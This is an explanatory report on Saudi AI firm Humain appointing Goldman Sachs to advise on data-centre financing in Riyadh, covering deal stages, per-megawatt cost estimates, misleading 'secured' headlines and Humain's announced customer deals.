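# Humain's hiring of Goldman Sachs to finance data centres in Saudi Arabia

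## What was reported and what an adviser's appointment means

Humain is a Saudi artificial intelligence (AI) company that builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops its own AI models. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, founded it in May 2025. In May 2026, the news agency Reuters reported that Humain had hired the American investment bank Goldman Sachs to advise on a financing package of at least 20 billion riyals ($5.33 billion) for data centres and chips in the Riyadh area. Hiring an adviser is an early step towards borrowing, but some websites then wrongly announced that Humain had secured the money.

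A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. In one built for AI, most of the computers contain GPUs (graphics processing units), the type of chip that trains and runs AI models. Hyperscalers are the companies that run computing on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They build their own data centres and also rent space in other people's. Capacity usually means the electric power a data centre can supply to its computers, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Saudi Arabia pegs its currency at 3.75 riyals to the dollar, so a lender working in dollars runs little exchange-rate risk on a Saudi project as long as the peg holds.

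### Humain

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs both PIF and Humain, announced the company on 12 May 2025, in the week of President Trump's visit to the kingdom. Humain was to streamline PIF's data centre projects, buy hardware and sell AI services at home and abroad, according to PIF's announcement, *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (Kelsey OMalia, 2025). PIF also moved an existing business, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, into Humain, Wamda (2025) reported.

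Tareq Amin, a Jordanian-American technologist, has been Humain's chief executive since its launch. According to the Milken Institute, he previously ran Aramco Digital, a subsidiary of the oil company Saudi Aramco. Aramco later took 49% of Humain in a deal that closed in November 2026, as Abdel Azim (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*.

On its website, Humain divides its business into four layers: infrastructure, cloud, data and models, and applications. Infrastructure means the data centres. The cloud business rents out computing and storage over the internet. The models include ALLaM, a large language model for Arabic that Humain developed with SDAIA, the Saudi government's data and AI authority. In applications, Humain has launched an operating system called Humain One. It also sells a laptop designed around AI.

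Fortune (2025) suggested that Humain's biggest effect might come from the data centres it leases to hyperscalers and AI companies. The Goldman package would finance this business. Rent from these tenants is the most obvious source of repayment, so a lender will care far more about the leases than about Humain's language model or laptop.

### The Reuters report of 19 May 2026

Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters's Federico Maccioni that Humain had "recently" hired Goldman Sachs and was looking to fund data centres and GPUs for 2 GW of capacity, around a third of its target for 2034. They asked for anonymity because the matter was not public. Both said the investment could require at least 20 billion riyals in financing. Only one gave a location, the Riyadh area. Humain and Goldman Sachs declined to comment, and PIF referred questions to Humain.

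The 20 billion riyal figure is a tentative minimum, since the investment "could" require that much or more. Maccioni's sources did not name a lender or give a timetable, interest rate or repayment period. They also did not say whether Humain wanted a bank loan, a bond, an Islamic financing or some mixture, or which company would borrow. Humain could borrow the money itself or set up a project company, which owns one project and borrows against that project's income. The split between buildings and chips is also unknown, as is the share of the 20 billion riyals that would be debt, since "financing" can include money from shareholders.

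The two anonymous sources are fairly strong evidence that Humain appointed Goldman Sachs, because they agreed with each other and neither company denied it, although declining to comment is not confirmation either. Only one source gave the location. Other outlets carried the news in the following days but added no further evidence. The newsletter EnterpriseAM's *Humain eyes SAR 20 bn Goldman-advised package for riyadh data centers* (2026), for instance, credited Reuters and added no sources of its own.

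The motive is easier to establish. Maccioni pointed to an International Energy Agency estimate that the world will invest $3.9 trillion in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can fund from their own balance sheets. EnterpriseAM took that to be the reason for bringing in Goldman. Pressure within Saudi Arabia probably mattered at least as much. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reported that Humain's growth had so far relied largely on state capital. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told her that PIF had made clear that the companies it owns must draw less on the state. PIF had also scaled back some of its giga-projects, the very large construction schemes it is best known for. Humain needed outside money but had no long record of borrowing to show potential funders.

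### What a financial adviser does

A financial adviser works for the borrower. The job starts with a financial model, a spreadsheet that forecasts the project's building costs, rents, running costs, interest and repayments period by period. Lenders use the model to check that the borrower will have enough cash each time a payment falls due, and that income over the life of the loan will cover the whole debt, according to the World Bank's *Key Issues in Developing Project Financed Transactions*. Suppose a data centre has 130 million riyals left in a year after running costs and owes 100 million in interest and principal, leaving a margin of 30 million. If a large tenant leaves and that cash falls by 40 million, the borrower misses a payment. The adviser adjusts the size of the loan, the repayment dates and the timing of construction until the margin is large enough for lenders and the loan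 is still large enough for the owner.

The next step is to settle the deal's structure, which means deciding which company borrows, what it pledges as security, and who bears the loss if the builder is late, the chips fail to arrive or a customer stops paying. FTI Consulting, which sells this kind of advice, describes its work as allocating such risks, developing and negotiating the contracts, and raising capital from commercial lenders, development finance institutions, export credit agencies and infrastructure funds. The description comes from a sales page, but the tasks are standard. In practice, raising capital means choosing which funders to approach, preparing the documents they will read, comparing their offers and negotiating the terms.

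The adviser can do all of this without putting up its own money. Arranging, underwriting and lending are different jobs. They are easiest to tell apart in a syndicated loan, in which two or more banks lend to one borrower under a single agreement. Blaise Gadanecz (2004), in *The syndicated loan market*, describes what each party to such a loan does and earns. The table adds the adviser to those parties.

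| Role | Task | Own money at risk | Usual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser | Builds the model, designs the structure and negotiates for the borrower | None | A retainer, plus a success fee when the financing closes |
| Arranger | Brings the group of lenders together and negotiates the terms | The part of the loan it keeps | An arrangement fee, paid up front |
| Underwriter | Guarantees the money even if too few lenders join | Whatever the other lenders leave | An underwriting fee, paid up front |
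| Lender | Supplies the money | Its share of the loan | Interest on the money drawn, and often a yearly commitment fee on the money not yet drawn |

One bank can hold several of these roles in the same deal. Gadanecz gives the example of a two-year, $250 million loan to the hotel company Starwood in 2001. Deutsche Bank arranged the loan, invited the other banks, administered it and lent part of the money, alongside Bank One, Citibank, Crédit Lyonnais and UBS. Starwood paid 1.25 percentage points over Libor, then the standard benchmark interest rate, on what it drew. It paid 0.175% a year on what it left undrawn, which would have come to $437,500 if it had drawn nothing for a full year. Lenders charge this fee because regulators make them hold capital against money they have promised but not yet lent.

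Fees for arranging loans vary widely with risk. PitchBook's *Leveraged Loan Primer* puts them at 1% to 5% of the total for borrowers with weak credit ratings, while large, highly rated companies pay little or nothing for a simple loan. On $5.33 billion, 1% to 5% would be $53 million to $267 million. Humain might well pay less because of its state owners, and an adviser's fee is separate from an arranger's. Maccioni's sources did not mention what Goldman would earn. If its contract is typical, much of its pay depends on the deal closing, which gives the bank a reason to close even when its client would do better to wait.

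Goldman Sachs takes on all of these roles for different clients, which helps to explain why people confuse them. In the issue that reported its work for Humain, EnterpriseAM also said the bank was reportedly the lead underwriter of SpaceX's share offering and was one of 13 lead managers on a dollar debt sale by the Saudi lender Alinma Bank. Goldman could later arrange Humain's debt, which would require a further appointment, or lend some of it, which would require a decision by its own credit committee. Maccioni's sources mentioned neither step.

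### From mandate to drawdown

A financing of this kind happens in steps, and the parties become a little more committed at each one. The order can vary. For example, when a few banks underwrite a whole loan, they commit first and look for other lenders afterwards.

The first step is the mandate, in which a client appoints a bank to advise on or arrange a deal. Banks often compete for an arranging mandate. According to PitchBook, they set out how they would place the loan and what interest rate they expect the market to demand. The winner signs a letter that binds the client to pay fees and normally binds both sides to confidentiality, but does not commit the bank to lend. By May 2026, Humain had appointed an adviser. If it chose a syndicated loan, it would still have to appoint arrangers.

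The bank then markets the loan by sounding out a few lenders informally. It sends a fuller set of documents to those that show interest and sign a confidentiality agreement. These lenders have not yet committed to lend, but their views on price are useful because a borrower that seeks too low a rate will raise too little. In PitchBook's illustration, one investor would lend $25 million at 2.75 percentage points over the benchmark but only $15 million at 2.5.

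Lenders who stay interested negotiate a term sheet, a short document setting out the amount, interest rate, repayment period, security and main conditions. It is usually non-binding, except for clauses on confidentiality, costs and sometimes a period of exclusive talks. Months can pass between an outline agreement and a loan. Humain and the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a Saudi state lender, agreed a framework in January 2026 that Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes as non-binding. They signed the first loans under it in November, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

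A commitment letter is a lender's first promise of money. The lender's credit committee has approved the loan, and the lender agrees to provide a stated amount if certain conditions hold, typically that the lawyers can agree the full contracts and that nothing seriously damages the borrower in the meantime. The borrower can then be fairly sure of the amount, but not of exactly what it will cost, because the interest rate may still change. According to PitchBook, arrangers began adding "market flex" clauses to these letters after the Russian debt crisis of 1998. These clauses let them raise the rate if too few investors come forward, and arrangers later also used them to lower it when demand was strong.

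Signing the loan agreement replaces the letter with a full contract. The lenders must now lend once the borrower has met the conditions, and commitment fees usually start to accrue. A project needs several other contracts at about the same time. The law firm Daeryun Law lists among them the operating agreement, government licences and a take-or-pay customer contract, under which the customer pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. Each of these deals with a risk that the lenders do not want to carry. Without a customer contract, for example, the lenders bear the risk that the data centre stands empty.

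Even then, the borrower cannot draw the loan until it meets the conditions precedent, such as obtaining permits, registering security and having the other contracts in force. Verdigris puts the usual wait at a few days or weeks for infrastructure projects. That seems optimistic for a Saudi AI data centre if the lenders first want to see export licences for American chips or a working grid connection, because the borrower controls neither. Once the borrower has met the conditions, the project reaches financial close, and the lenders must then pay with few or no further conditions.

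Drawdown, when the lender actually pays out the money, can take years. The builder takes the loan in portions as its bills arrive and pays interest only on what it has taken. Lenders can generally refuse further portions if the builder has broken the loan agreement, so funding can stop halfway through construction even after the loan has closed.

### The headlines that said "secured"

The claim that Humain had its money in May 2026 leaves out every step in that sequence after the first. One unsigned article was headlined *Humain Secures 20 Billion Riyals Financing for 2GW Riyadh Data Centers*, although according to its opening sentence Humain had engaged Goldman Sachs to advise on a financing package. The article also mistakenly gave 2 GW as the goal for 2034, when Maccioni's sources had called it about a third of that goal.

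The summary of Alvaro de la Maza's *Saudi AI Firm Humain Secures $5.3B Data Center Financing* lists the sum as raised, with Goldman Sachs and PIF as the sources. But Goldman was hired as an adviser, not an investor, and nobody had reported a contribution from PIF. The article itself says Humain enlisted Goldman "to orchestrate" a financing, which is much closer to the truth. Someone who read only the headline and summary would have thought that Humain had already raised the $5.3 billion.

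*Goldman Sachs to arrange $5.3bn financing for Humain's data centers* (Ismail, 2026) makes a smaller error when it calls Goldman "an advisor to arrange" the package. The phrase is harmless in everyday English, but in banking an arranger has agreed to form the group of lenders and usually keeps part of the loan. Reuters had not reported that Goldman would do either. EnterpriseAM accurately wrote the same day that Humain "eyes" a "Goldman-advised" package.

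Reports of completed financings give specific details. After the American computing company CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan for AI hardware on 10 August 2026, Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, named the arrangers (JPMorgan and Mitsubishi UFJ) and the subsidiary that borrowed, and gave a maturity of about five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out*, gave the exact amount and the number of banks, 12. Reporting on Humain in May gave only a minimum amount and the name of an adviser. Nearly four months later, in September, Hancock reported that the company was still looking for outside investors to pay for new data centres.

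## Working out what 2 gigawatts would cost

Dividing 20 billion riyals by 2,000 MW gives 10 million riyals, or $2.67 million, per megawatt. Humain is paying a contractor more than three times that rate for data centres without chips, and the chips cost more than the buildings. The final package will pay for only part of the 2 GW unless it is many times the minimum that Maccioni's sources gave.

### The cost of the buildings

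The best evidence on price is a contract Humain has already signed. In March 2026, Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi-listed technology company, agreed to design and build a 50 MW AI data centre within 12 months. Middle East AI News (2026) put the value at 1.88 billion riyals ($501 million), or about $10 million per megawatt. In August, Humain added another 200 MW, to be built in phases, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026).

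MIS disclosed the value of the enlarged contract only as more than 689% of its 2025 revenue. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah worked this out as about 8.8 billion riyals in *إم آي إس" ترفع عقد "هيوماين" فوق 8.8 مليار* (2026). Nexithon Technologies gives a slightly more exact minimum of 8.77 billion ($2.34 billion), or about $9.4 million per megawatt. The later buildings seem to be a little cheaper than the first. In October MIS received two work orders worth about 1.71 billion riyals each, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *إم آي إس" تتلقى أمري عمل من "هيوماين* (2026). The extra 200 MW costs roughly 6.9 billion riyals, enough for four such orders, so each is probably for 50 MW. That would be $9.1 million per megawatt.

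For this money MIS does the engineering, buys the equipment and puts up the buildings. The price includes value-added tax, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *إم آي إس" توقع عقدا مع "سدايا" بـ 64.6 مليون ريال* (2026). Saudi Arabia charges 15%, which a business can usually reclaim, so the net cost to Humain may be about $8.1 million per megawatt. Humain also has costs outside the contract. Nexithon Technologies mentions a separate $52.7 million package for the engineering firm Edarat to design and supervise the 200 MW expansion, and Infra is lending separately for substations and transmission lines. Al-Eqtisadiah's account of the contract does not mention chips, and the price is far too low to include them.

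The size of the job is a risk, because the contract is worth nearly seven times MIS's 2025 revenue. A lender would want to know whether the company has enough staff and cash for the work, since construction delays would also delay the rent.

Humain's next large contract points to a similar price. In October 2026 the company invited bids to build a 100 MW data centre at Al Sa'ad, in the east of Riyadh, with an option to expand it to 200 MW. The business magazine MEED estimated the contract's value at $1 billion in *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). This is weaker evidence than a signed contract because bidders may ask for more or less. If the $1 billion covers only the first 100 MW, the price is $10 million per megawatt. If it also covers the option, the price is $5 million per megawatt, which looks implausibly low beside what MIS is charging.

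Both prices are ordinary for the region. *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive for data centre builds*, from Technical Review Middle East, gives a regional average of $9.93 per watt, or $9.93 million per megawatt, the lowest in the world. In its *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook*, the property firm JLL forecasts a global average of $11.3 million per megawatt for 2026, up from $7.7 million in 2020. So $10 million per megawatt is a fair round figure for Humain. At that price, buildings for 2 GW would cost about $20 billion excluding chips, nearly four times the reported minimum.

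### The cost with chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks large AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* puts the full cost at $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. JLL's figure of $11.3 million per megawatt excludes computing equipment, which it says can add up to $25 million. That brings JLL's total to as much as $36.3 million per megawatt, or $36.3 billion per gigawatt.

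Epoch AI measures a data centre's gigawatts by the power that reaches the computers. The whole site needs more, mainly for cooling. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that the site's peak demand is 1.2 times the computers' power at a hyperscaler's data centre and 1.4 times elsewhere. The cost per gigawatt is therefore lower when measured by the whole site's power, typically $30 billion. Maccioni did not specify which measure his sources used. Two gigawatts would cost $76 billion by the first measure and $60 billion by the second, both far more than $5.33 billion.

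Companies that make the hardware give higher figures. Young Liu, chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, said a gigawatt with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Such a site would hold up to 3,557 racks of servers at about $9.1 million each, so the racks alone would cost $32 billion. In June 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a gigawatt cost $50 billion to $60 billion and would soon cost $80 billion to $100 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s GTC Taipei 2026 keynote* (2026).

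The estimates differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about newer chips. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every generation because it found that the price of AI chips per watt had hardly changed over time, whereas Huang expects a steep rise. Epoch AI's $38 billion is lower than either hardware company's figure, so the reported sum would cover a larger share of it. Humain could well pay more, because it would be buying for sites that open in 2027 or later.

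The table applies each price to the 2 GW and to the $5.33 billion. The first two rows are for buildings without chips.

| Source of the price | Cost per MW | Cost of 2 GW | Capacity that $5.33 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIS contract, with tax | $9.4 million | $19 billion | 570 MW |
| Al Sa'ad tender, MEED estimate | $10 million | $20 billion | 530 MW |
| Epoch AI, with chips | $38 million | $76 billion | 140 MW |
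| Foxconn, with Vera Rubin chips | up to $47 million | up to $94 billion | at least 113 MW |
| Nvidia, June 2026 | $50–60 million | $100–120 billion | 89–107 MW |
| Nvidia, "soon" | $80–100 million | $160–200 billion | 53–67 MW |

Infra's loan to Humain for GPUs is capped at 1.1 billion riyals for about 25 MW, which Nexithon Technologies calculates is $11.7 million per megawatt. That is less than half of Epoch AI's figure of $26 million for servers and networking, most likely because the loan covers only part of the purchase, although Humain may also be buying cheaper chips than Epoch AI assumes.

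Chips also have to be replaced much sooner than buildings. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimated that a 1 GW data centre in the United States would cost about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs such as electricity and staff, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. The annual cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. American power prices and taxes do not apply in Riyadh, but a shorter chip lifespan would raise annual costs there too. Financiers of 2 GW of buildings have to consider whether tenants will still want them in 15 years, compared with three to seven years for the chips.

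### The Al Sa'ad campus

Humain's largest site is a 24 square kilometre campus at Al Sa'ad. The newsletter Middle East AI News reported that it has six plots of 1 GW each and that construction began in March 2026. The first phase covers two of the plots, and Humain says it will deliver 1 GW by 2027. The newsletter does not explain why two 1 GW plots would deliver only 1 GW, but Humain may plan to fill each one halfway by then. These details need some caution. The newsletter is written with the help of AI, and the same issue gives the value of the original 50 MW contract with MIS when describing the 250 MW project.

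Humain's plans for the site are far enough along that it has hired a contractor for the infrastructure. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported the award in September, on the basis of "early contractor involvement". This means the contractor joins before the design is finished and helps to work out the cost and the building sequence. It can prevent expensive redesigns later, but the client usually does not yet have a firm price, which lenders generally want before they commit.

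In October Humain also awarded a $200 million contract for one of its data centres in the city to the Egyptian contractor Hassan Allam Construction and India's Sterling & Wilson, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026). At $10 million per megawatt, that would pay for about 20 MW. It is not clear whether this building or the MIS ones will be at Al Sa'ad.

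The timetable looks optimistic. For the large data centres in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total site power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Counting from March 2026, Humain would reach 1 GW between March 2027 and late 2029 at those speeds. But it was still inviting bids for 100 MW at Al Sa'ad in October 2026. The two MIS work orders issued that month allow 16 months each, so they run to about February 2028. Even if all 250 MW of the MIS work and all 200 MW of the tender were finished by the end of 2027, they would give Humain less than half a gigawatt.

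Much less than that is running now. Middle East AI News reported that Humain operates computing systems with the American companies AMD and Cisco and has opened a cloud service, built on Nvidia chips, for Saudi government clients. It gave no total in megawatts. The first MIS data centre should be ready around March 2027, if its 12 months run from the signing of the contract. Humain is also building outside Riyadh, including 100 MW with the developer DataVolt at Oxagon, the industrial district of the NEOM development on the Red Sea, according to Nexithon Technologies. Oxagon is probably not part of the package, since one of Maccioni's sources placed the Goldman-advised data centres in the Riyadh area.

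The 2 GW in the Reuters report may well be the first two plots at Al Sa'ad. The capacity matches, the campus is in the right city, and construction there had started two months before the report. However, Maccioni's sources did not name the site. They said 2 GW was about a third of Humain's 2034 target, and two plots are a third of the campus, but this match is weak evidence because the target and the campus are both about 6 GW. The strongest reason for doubt is that Humain promises only 1 GW from the first phase. The package could also include the MIS buildings and other sites around the city.

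### How the capacity targets fit together

Humain has raised its target for 2030. The trade magazine Gulf Construction reported an earlier plan for 1.9 GW of new capacity by that year. In November 2026, PIF and Aramco put the goal at 3 GW by 2030 in a joint statement, reproduced by Abdel Azim, on Aramco's purchase of its stake in Humain. The Reuters report implied about 6 GW by 2034.

The newer 2030 figure presumably replaces the older one. It is compatible with the 2034 target, since Humain could reach 3 GW in 2030 and add another 3 GW by 2034. But the shareholders' statement did not mention 2034, so it is unclear whether that target still stands. Middle East AI News gives 6 GW by 2030, which conflicts with both Reuters and the statement. It probably attached the 2034 figure to the wrong year.

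The statement did not explain the increase from 1.9 GW to 3 GW either. The 3 GW figure appears without a list of sites or a budget in the closing description of the company, a section that press releases usually reuse. At Epoch AI's price, the additional 1.1 GW would cost about $42 billion, while Aramco's cash contribution for 2026 is $2.6 billion. Lenders will therefore give more weight to the buildings Humain has ordered than to its announced capacity.

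### What 20 billion riyals could pay for

The sum would be too small for 2 gigawatts of data centres even if it excluded the chips, since the buildings alone would cost about $20 billion. Maccioni's sources also said that Humain wanted to fund both data centres and GPUs.

Customers could bring their own chips. JLL notes that tenants typically pay for the computing equipment, while the landlord provides the building, power and cooling. If hyperscalers took most of the 2 GW on those terms, Humain's bill would fall from around $76 billion towards $20 billion. That would still be almost four times the reported minimum, and Humain would have to pay for any chips it wanted to own and rent out through its cloud business.

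The 20 billion riyals could also be only the borrowed part of the cost, with shareholders paying the rest. If lenders provided 70%, a loan of $5.33 billion would support a project costing $7.6 billion, enough for 200 MW with chips or 760 MW of buildings alone. At that ratio, 2 GW of buildings would require $14 billion in loans, even if tenants supplied every chip. With a loan of only $5.33 billion, Humain's owners and other investors would have to provide nearly $15 billion for the buildings, which is hard to reconcile with PIF's wish for its companies to rely less on state money.

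The most likely explanation is therefore that the financing would cover a first phase. Humain may intend to build 2 GW and have asked Goldman Sachs to help raise enough to begin, then borrow more as customers sign up. The words "at least" allow for this. Humain also orders capacity in small amounts: 50 MW from MIS at first, then 200 MW more in phases, then 100 MW at Al Sa'ad with an option on another 100 MW. The $2.5 billion fund it is planning would likewise help to finance 250 MW. Borrowing in stages would also suit lenders, who could see whether the first buildings found tenants before financing the next ones.

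The sums are at least of the right order of magnitude for this. The MIS contract and the first 100 MW of the tender would together cost about $3.3 billion. A package of $5.33 billion would cover both and leave about $2 billion. At Epoch AI's price, that would buy servers and networking for a little over 75 MW. This shows only what such a package could buy, since Humain enlarged the MIS contract three months after the Reuters report and the planned fund is supposed to help pay for the same buildings.

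The main objection is that Maccioni's sources connected the 20 billion riyals with the whole 2 GW and did not mention phases. They may have confused the size of the programme with that of the first financing, or known only a very low minimum for the full cost. A currency mix-up is also possible, since $20 billion is about what the buildings for 2 GW would cost, but that coincidence is the only evidence for it. The reporting does not settle which explanation is right. If the package is a first phase, completing all 2 GW with chips at Epoch AI's price would take about 14 packages of the same size.

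## Signing customers whose payments can repay the debt

By early December 2026 Humain had announced deals for about 900 MW with five outside customers, but neither Humain nor the customers had published terms that oblige anyone to pay. Even if every deal became a firm contract, they would fill less than half of the 2 GW. More than four-fifths of the announced capacity would go to two companies, xAI and Together AI, that Humain or its shareholder Aramco has helped to fund.

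### What lenders look for in a contract

Since rent has to repay the loan, a lender looks first at the offtake agreements, which are customers' long-term contracts to rent or buy capacity. If Amazon signs a 15-year contract, the lender mostly takes the small risk that Amazon stops paying, rather than relying on Humain's forecast of what customers will pay for computing in the 2030s, as it would have to if there were no contract.

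A customer's credit depends on which company signs the contract. A large group may sign through a local subsidiary that owns very little, so lenders ask for a guarantee from the parent. A startup has no wealthy parent company, so lenders may want a deposit or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not.

The contract should also last at least as long as the loan. Suppose Humain borrows $350 million and repays it in ten equal yearly instalments, but its only tenant has signed for five years. If the tenant then leaves, Humain still owes $175 million and must find a replacement at the market rent. Some lenders accept such a gap. CoreWeave's loan of about five years depends on income from three-year customer contracts, according to Global Data Center Hub, so its lenders are betting that there will still be demand for the chips in years four and five.

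Take-or-pay terms matter most when a customer needs less capacity than it expected. If a customer reserves 50 MW, uses 20 MW and pays only for what it uses, the landlord's income from it is 60% lower than under take-or-pay, while the loan repayments stay the same.

Lenders also check when the customer can end the contract. Many contracts allow a customer to leave if the data centre fails repeatedly. A right to leave at will is much more dangerous, unless the customer must make an exit payment large enough to clear the remaining debt. If the data centre is delivered late, the landlord typically pays damages for each day or week of delay, and the customer may cancel after a final deadline. The landlord tries to recover the damages from its builder, but builders usually cap what they will pay. Even without a cap, Humain could not count on recovering much, because a builder as small as MIS could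 not easily absorb a large claim.

### The deals Humain has announced

The largest customer deal is with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. In November 2025 Humain and xAI signed a "framework agreement" for a data centre of 500 MW or more, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. Musk said in Washington that xAI planned to develop it, as Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported. It would begin with a 50 MW stage, according to Gill's *Elon Musk Announces xAI, Humain, Nvidia Partnership To Launch 500MW Project* (2025). No lease or opening date seems to have followed.

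Since then xAI has concentrated on its own sites. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, put its total at nearly 1.44 million GPUs once that expansion is complete. SpaceX also rents computing to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. With computing to spare, SpaceX has less need to rent from Humain, although such a profitable business could also make it want more capacity from any source. Price may be the bigger obstacle. An early draft of SpaceX's IPO filing put the cost of xAI's first two clusters at its Colossus II site at $2.7 million per megawatt, less than a third of what Humain is paying MIS. SpaceX removed the figure from a later version, so it deserves some caution, but a customer that can build so cheaply will bargain hard over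 rent.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has the best credit of any customer on the list, but its plans seem to have shrunk. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) described plans for up to 150,000 AI chips at a site in Riyadh called the AI Zone. At the LEAP technology conference in August 2026, Amazon promised up to 50 MW at the site by 2028, which is a third of a kilowatt for each of the 150,000 chips. Humain's latest order from Nvidia allows 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts per GPU, and at that rate 50 MW would run only 15,000 to 21,000 of them. Either AWS has cut the project or the 50 MW is a first stage.

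It is also unclear whether AWS would pay Humain any rent. Amazon says AWS will make the capacity available "together with HUMAIN", which could mean the two would sell computing to other companies as partners. In that case the income would depend on those companies, and Amazon's credit would be of little help to a lender.

Together AI is a San Francisco startup that rents out computing for open-source AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. Its deal, also announced at LEAP, is the most detailed. The startup announced a new 250 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia and expects more than $5 billion in "gross annualized revenue" in the first year. Humain is to supply 120,000 chips, with 7,000 due by November 2026 and the rest in 2027, and Together AI will pay Humain part of what it earns from them, according to Techstrong.it. The companies did not disclose the split, the length of the contract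 or any minimum payment.

A share of revenue with no minimum payment is much weaker security for lenders than a take-or-pay contract. Humain would buy the chips and earn little if Together AI could not rent them out. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 million per megawatt for servers and networking, equipping 250 MW would cost $6.5 billion, more than the whole package that Reuters reported. The buildings would add about $2.5 billion, bringing the total to about $9 billion. If Humain received half of the expected revenue, it would collect $2.5 billion a year before paying for electricity and staff. If Together AI earned a fifth of what it expects, Humain's half would be $500 million a year.

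The forecast is ambitious. Earning $5 billion a year from 120,000 chips would require about $4.76 per chip per hour, with no idle time. Together AI would also have to find customers quickly, because the site would roughly triple the company's capacity. Investors valued the company at $8.3 billion in July 2026, less than the data centre is likely to cost.

In October 2026, Nebius, an AI cloud company, signed a preliminary framework for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, half of the site's first 100 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. NEOM announced the deal on 21 October (Baxtel, *Data Center News*, 2026). Nexithon Technologies expects capacity to arrive in phases from the last quarter of 2027, whereas MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) gives 2028 for the first 100 MW. Nexithon Technologies also treats the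 deal as the first real sign of demand, which overstates what a preliminary framework shows.

The day after NEOM's announcement, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW of a new Nvidia order would go to an unnamed American customer. The target date is June 2027, and the project still needs final agreements, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). If this customer uses the first MIS building, which is due around March 2027, Humain will have about three months to install and test some of Nvidia's newest chips.

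Other partnerships involve little or no capacity so far. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists the software company Adobe as a Humain partner but gives no figure in megawatts. Microsoft's August 2026 agreement will at first cover Humain's Arabic models and joint engineering work, according to Humain. Reflection AI, which develops downloadable models, will run them on Saudi infrastructure, but The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026) describes renting Humain's computing as only "under exploration".

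The Saudi government already uses Humain's cloud service. It may also use xAI's Grok models through Humain One, under a plan that Analytics India Magazine reported. Aramco, a shareholder, is also an obvious customer because an oil company of its size needs a great deal of computing. There are no published figures for how many megawatts either needs.

### Adding up the megawatts

In the table, "preliminary" means the parties still have to agree a final contract, and "undisclosed" means they have not said whether the customer must pay. A "binding" deal would be a signed contract that obliges the customer to pay. Public evidence does not show that any of the eight deals is binding.

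| Customer | Capacity | Type of deal | Expected start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW or more | Framework agreement | Not given | Preliminary |
| Together AI | 250 MW | Share of revenue | Late 2026 to 2027 | Undisclosed |
| AWS | Up to 50 MW | Joint offer of capacity | By 2028 | Undisclosed |
| Unnamed US customer | 50 MW | Awaiting final agreement | June 2027 | Preliminary |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW, at Oxagon | Framework agreement | Late 2027 or 2028 | Preliminary |
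| Saudi government | Not given | Cloud services | Already running | Undisclosed |
| Aramco | Not given | Not given | Not given | Undisclosed |
| Adobe | Not given | Partnership | Not given | Undisclosed |

Humain therefore has no publicly known binding contracts for any of the 2,000 MW, though it may have signed some in private, which is common in this business. Infra's lending rules suggest Humain has made some progress, since they require customers to have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity, or to be in advanced negotiation, by financial close. But Infra's loan for chips covers only about 25 MW.

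The announced megawatts add up to 900 MW, or 45% of the 2 GW. Excluding Nebius, because Oxagon is not near Riyadh, leaves 850 MW. That total may still count one customer twice, because the unnamed American company could be xAI or AWS. It wants 50 MW, the same size as xAI's first stage and AWS's commitment.

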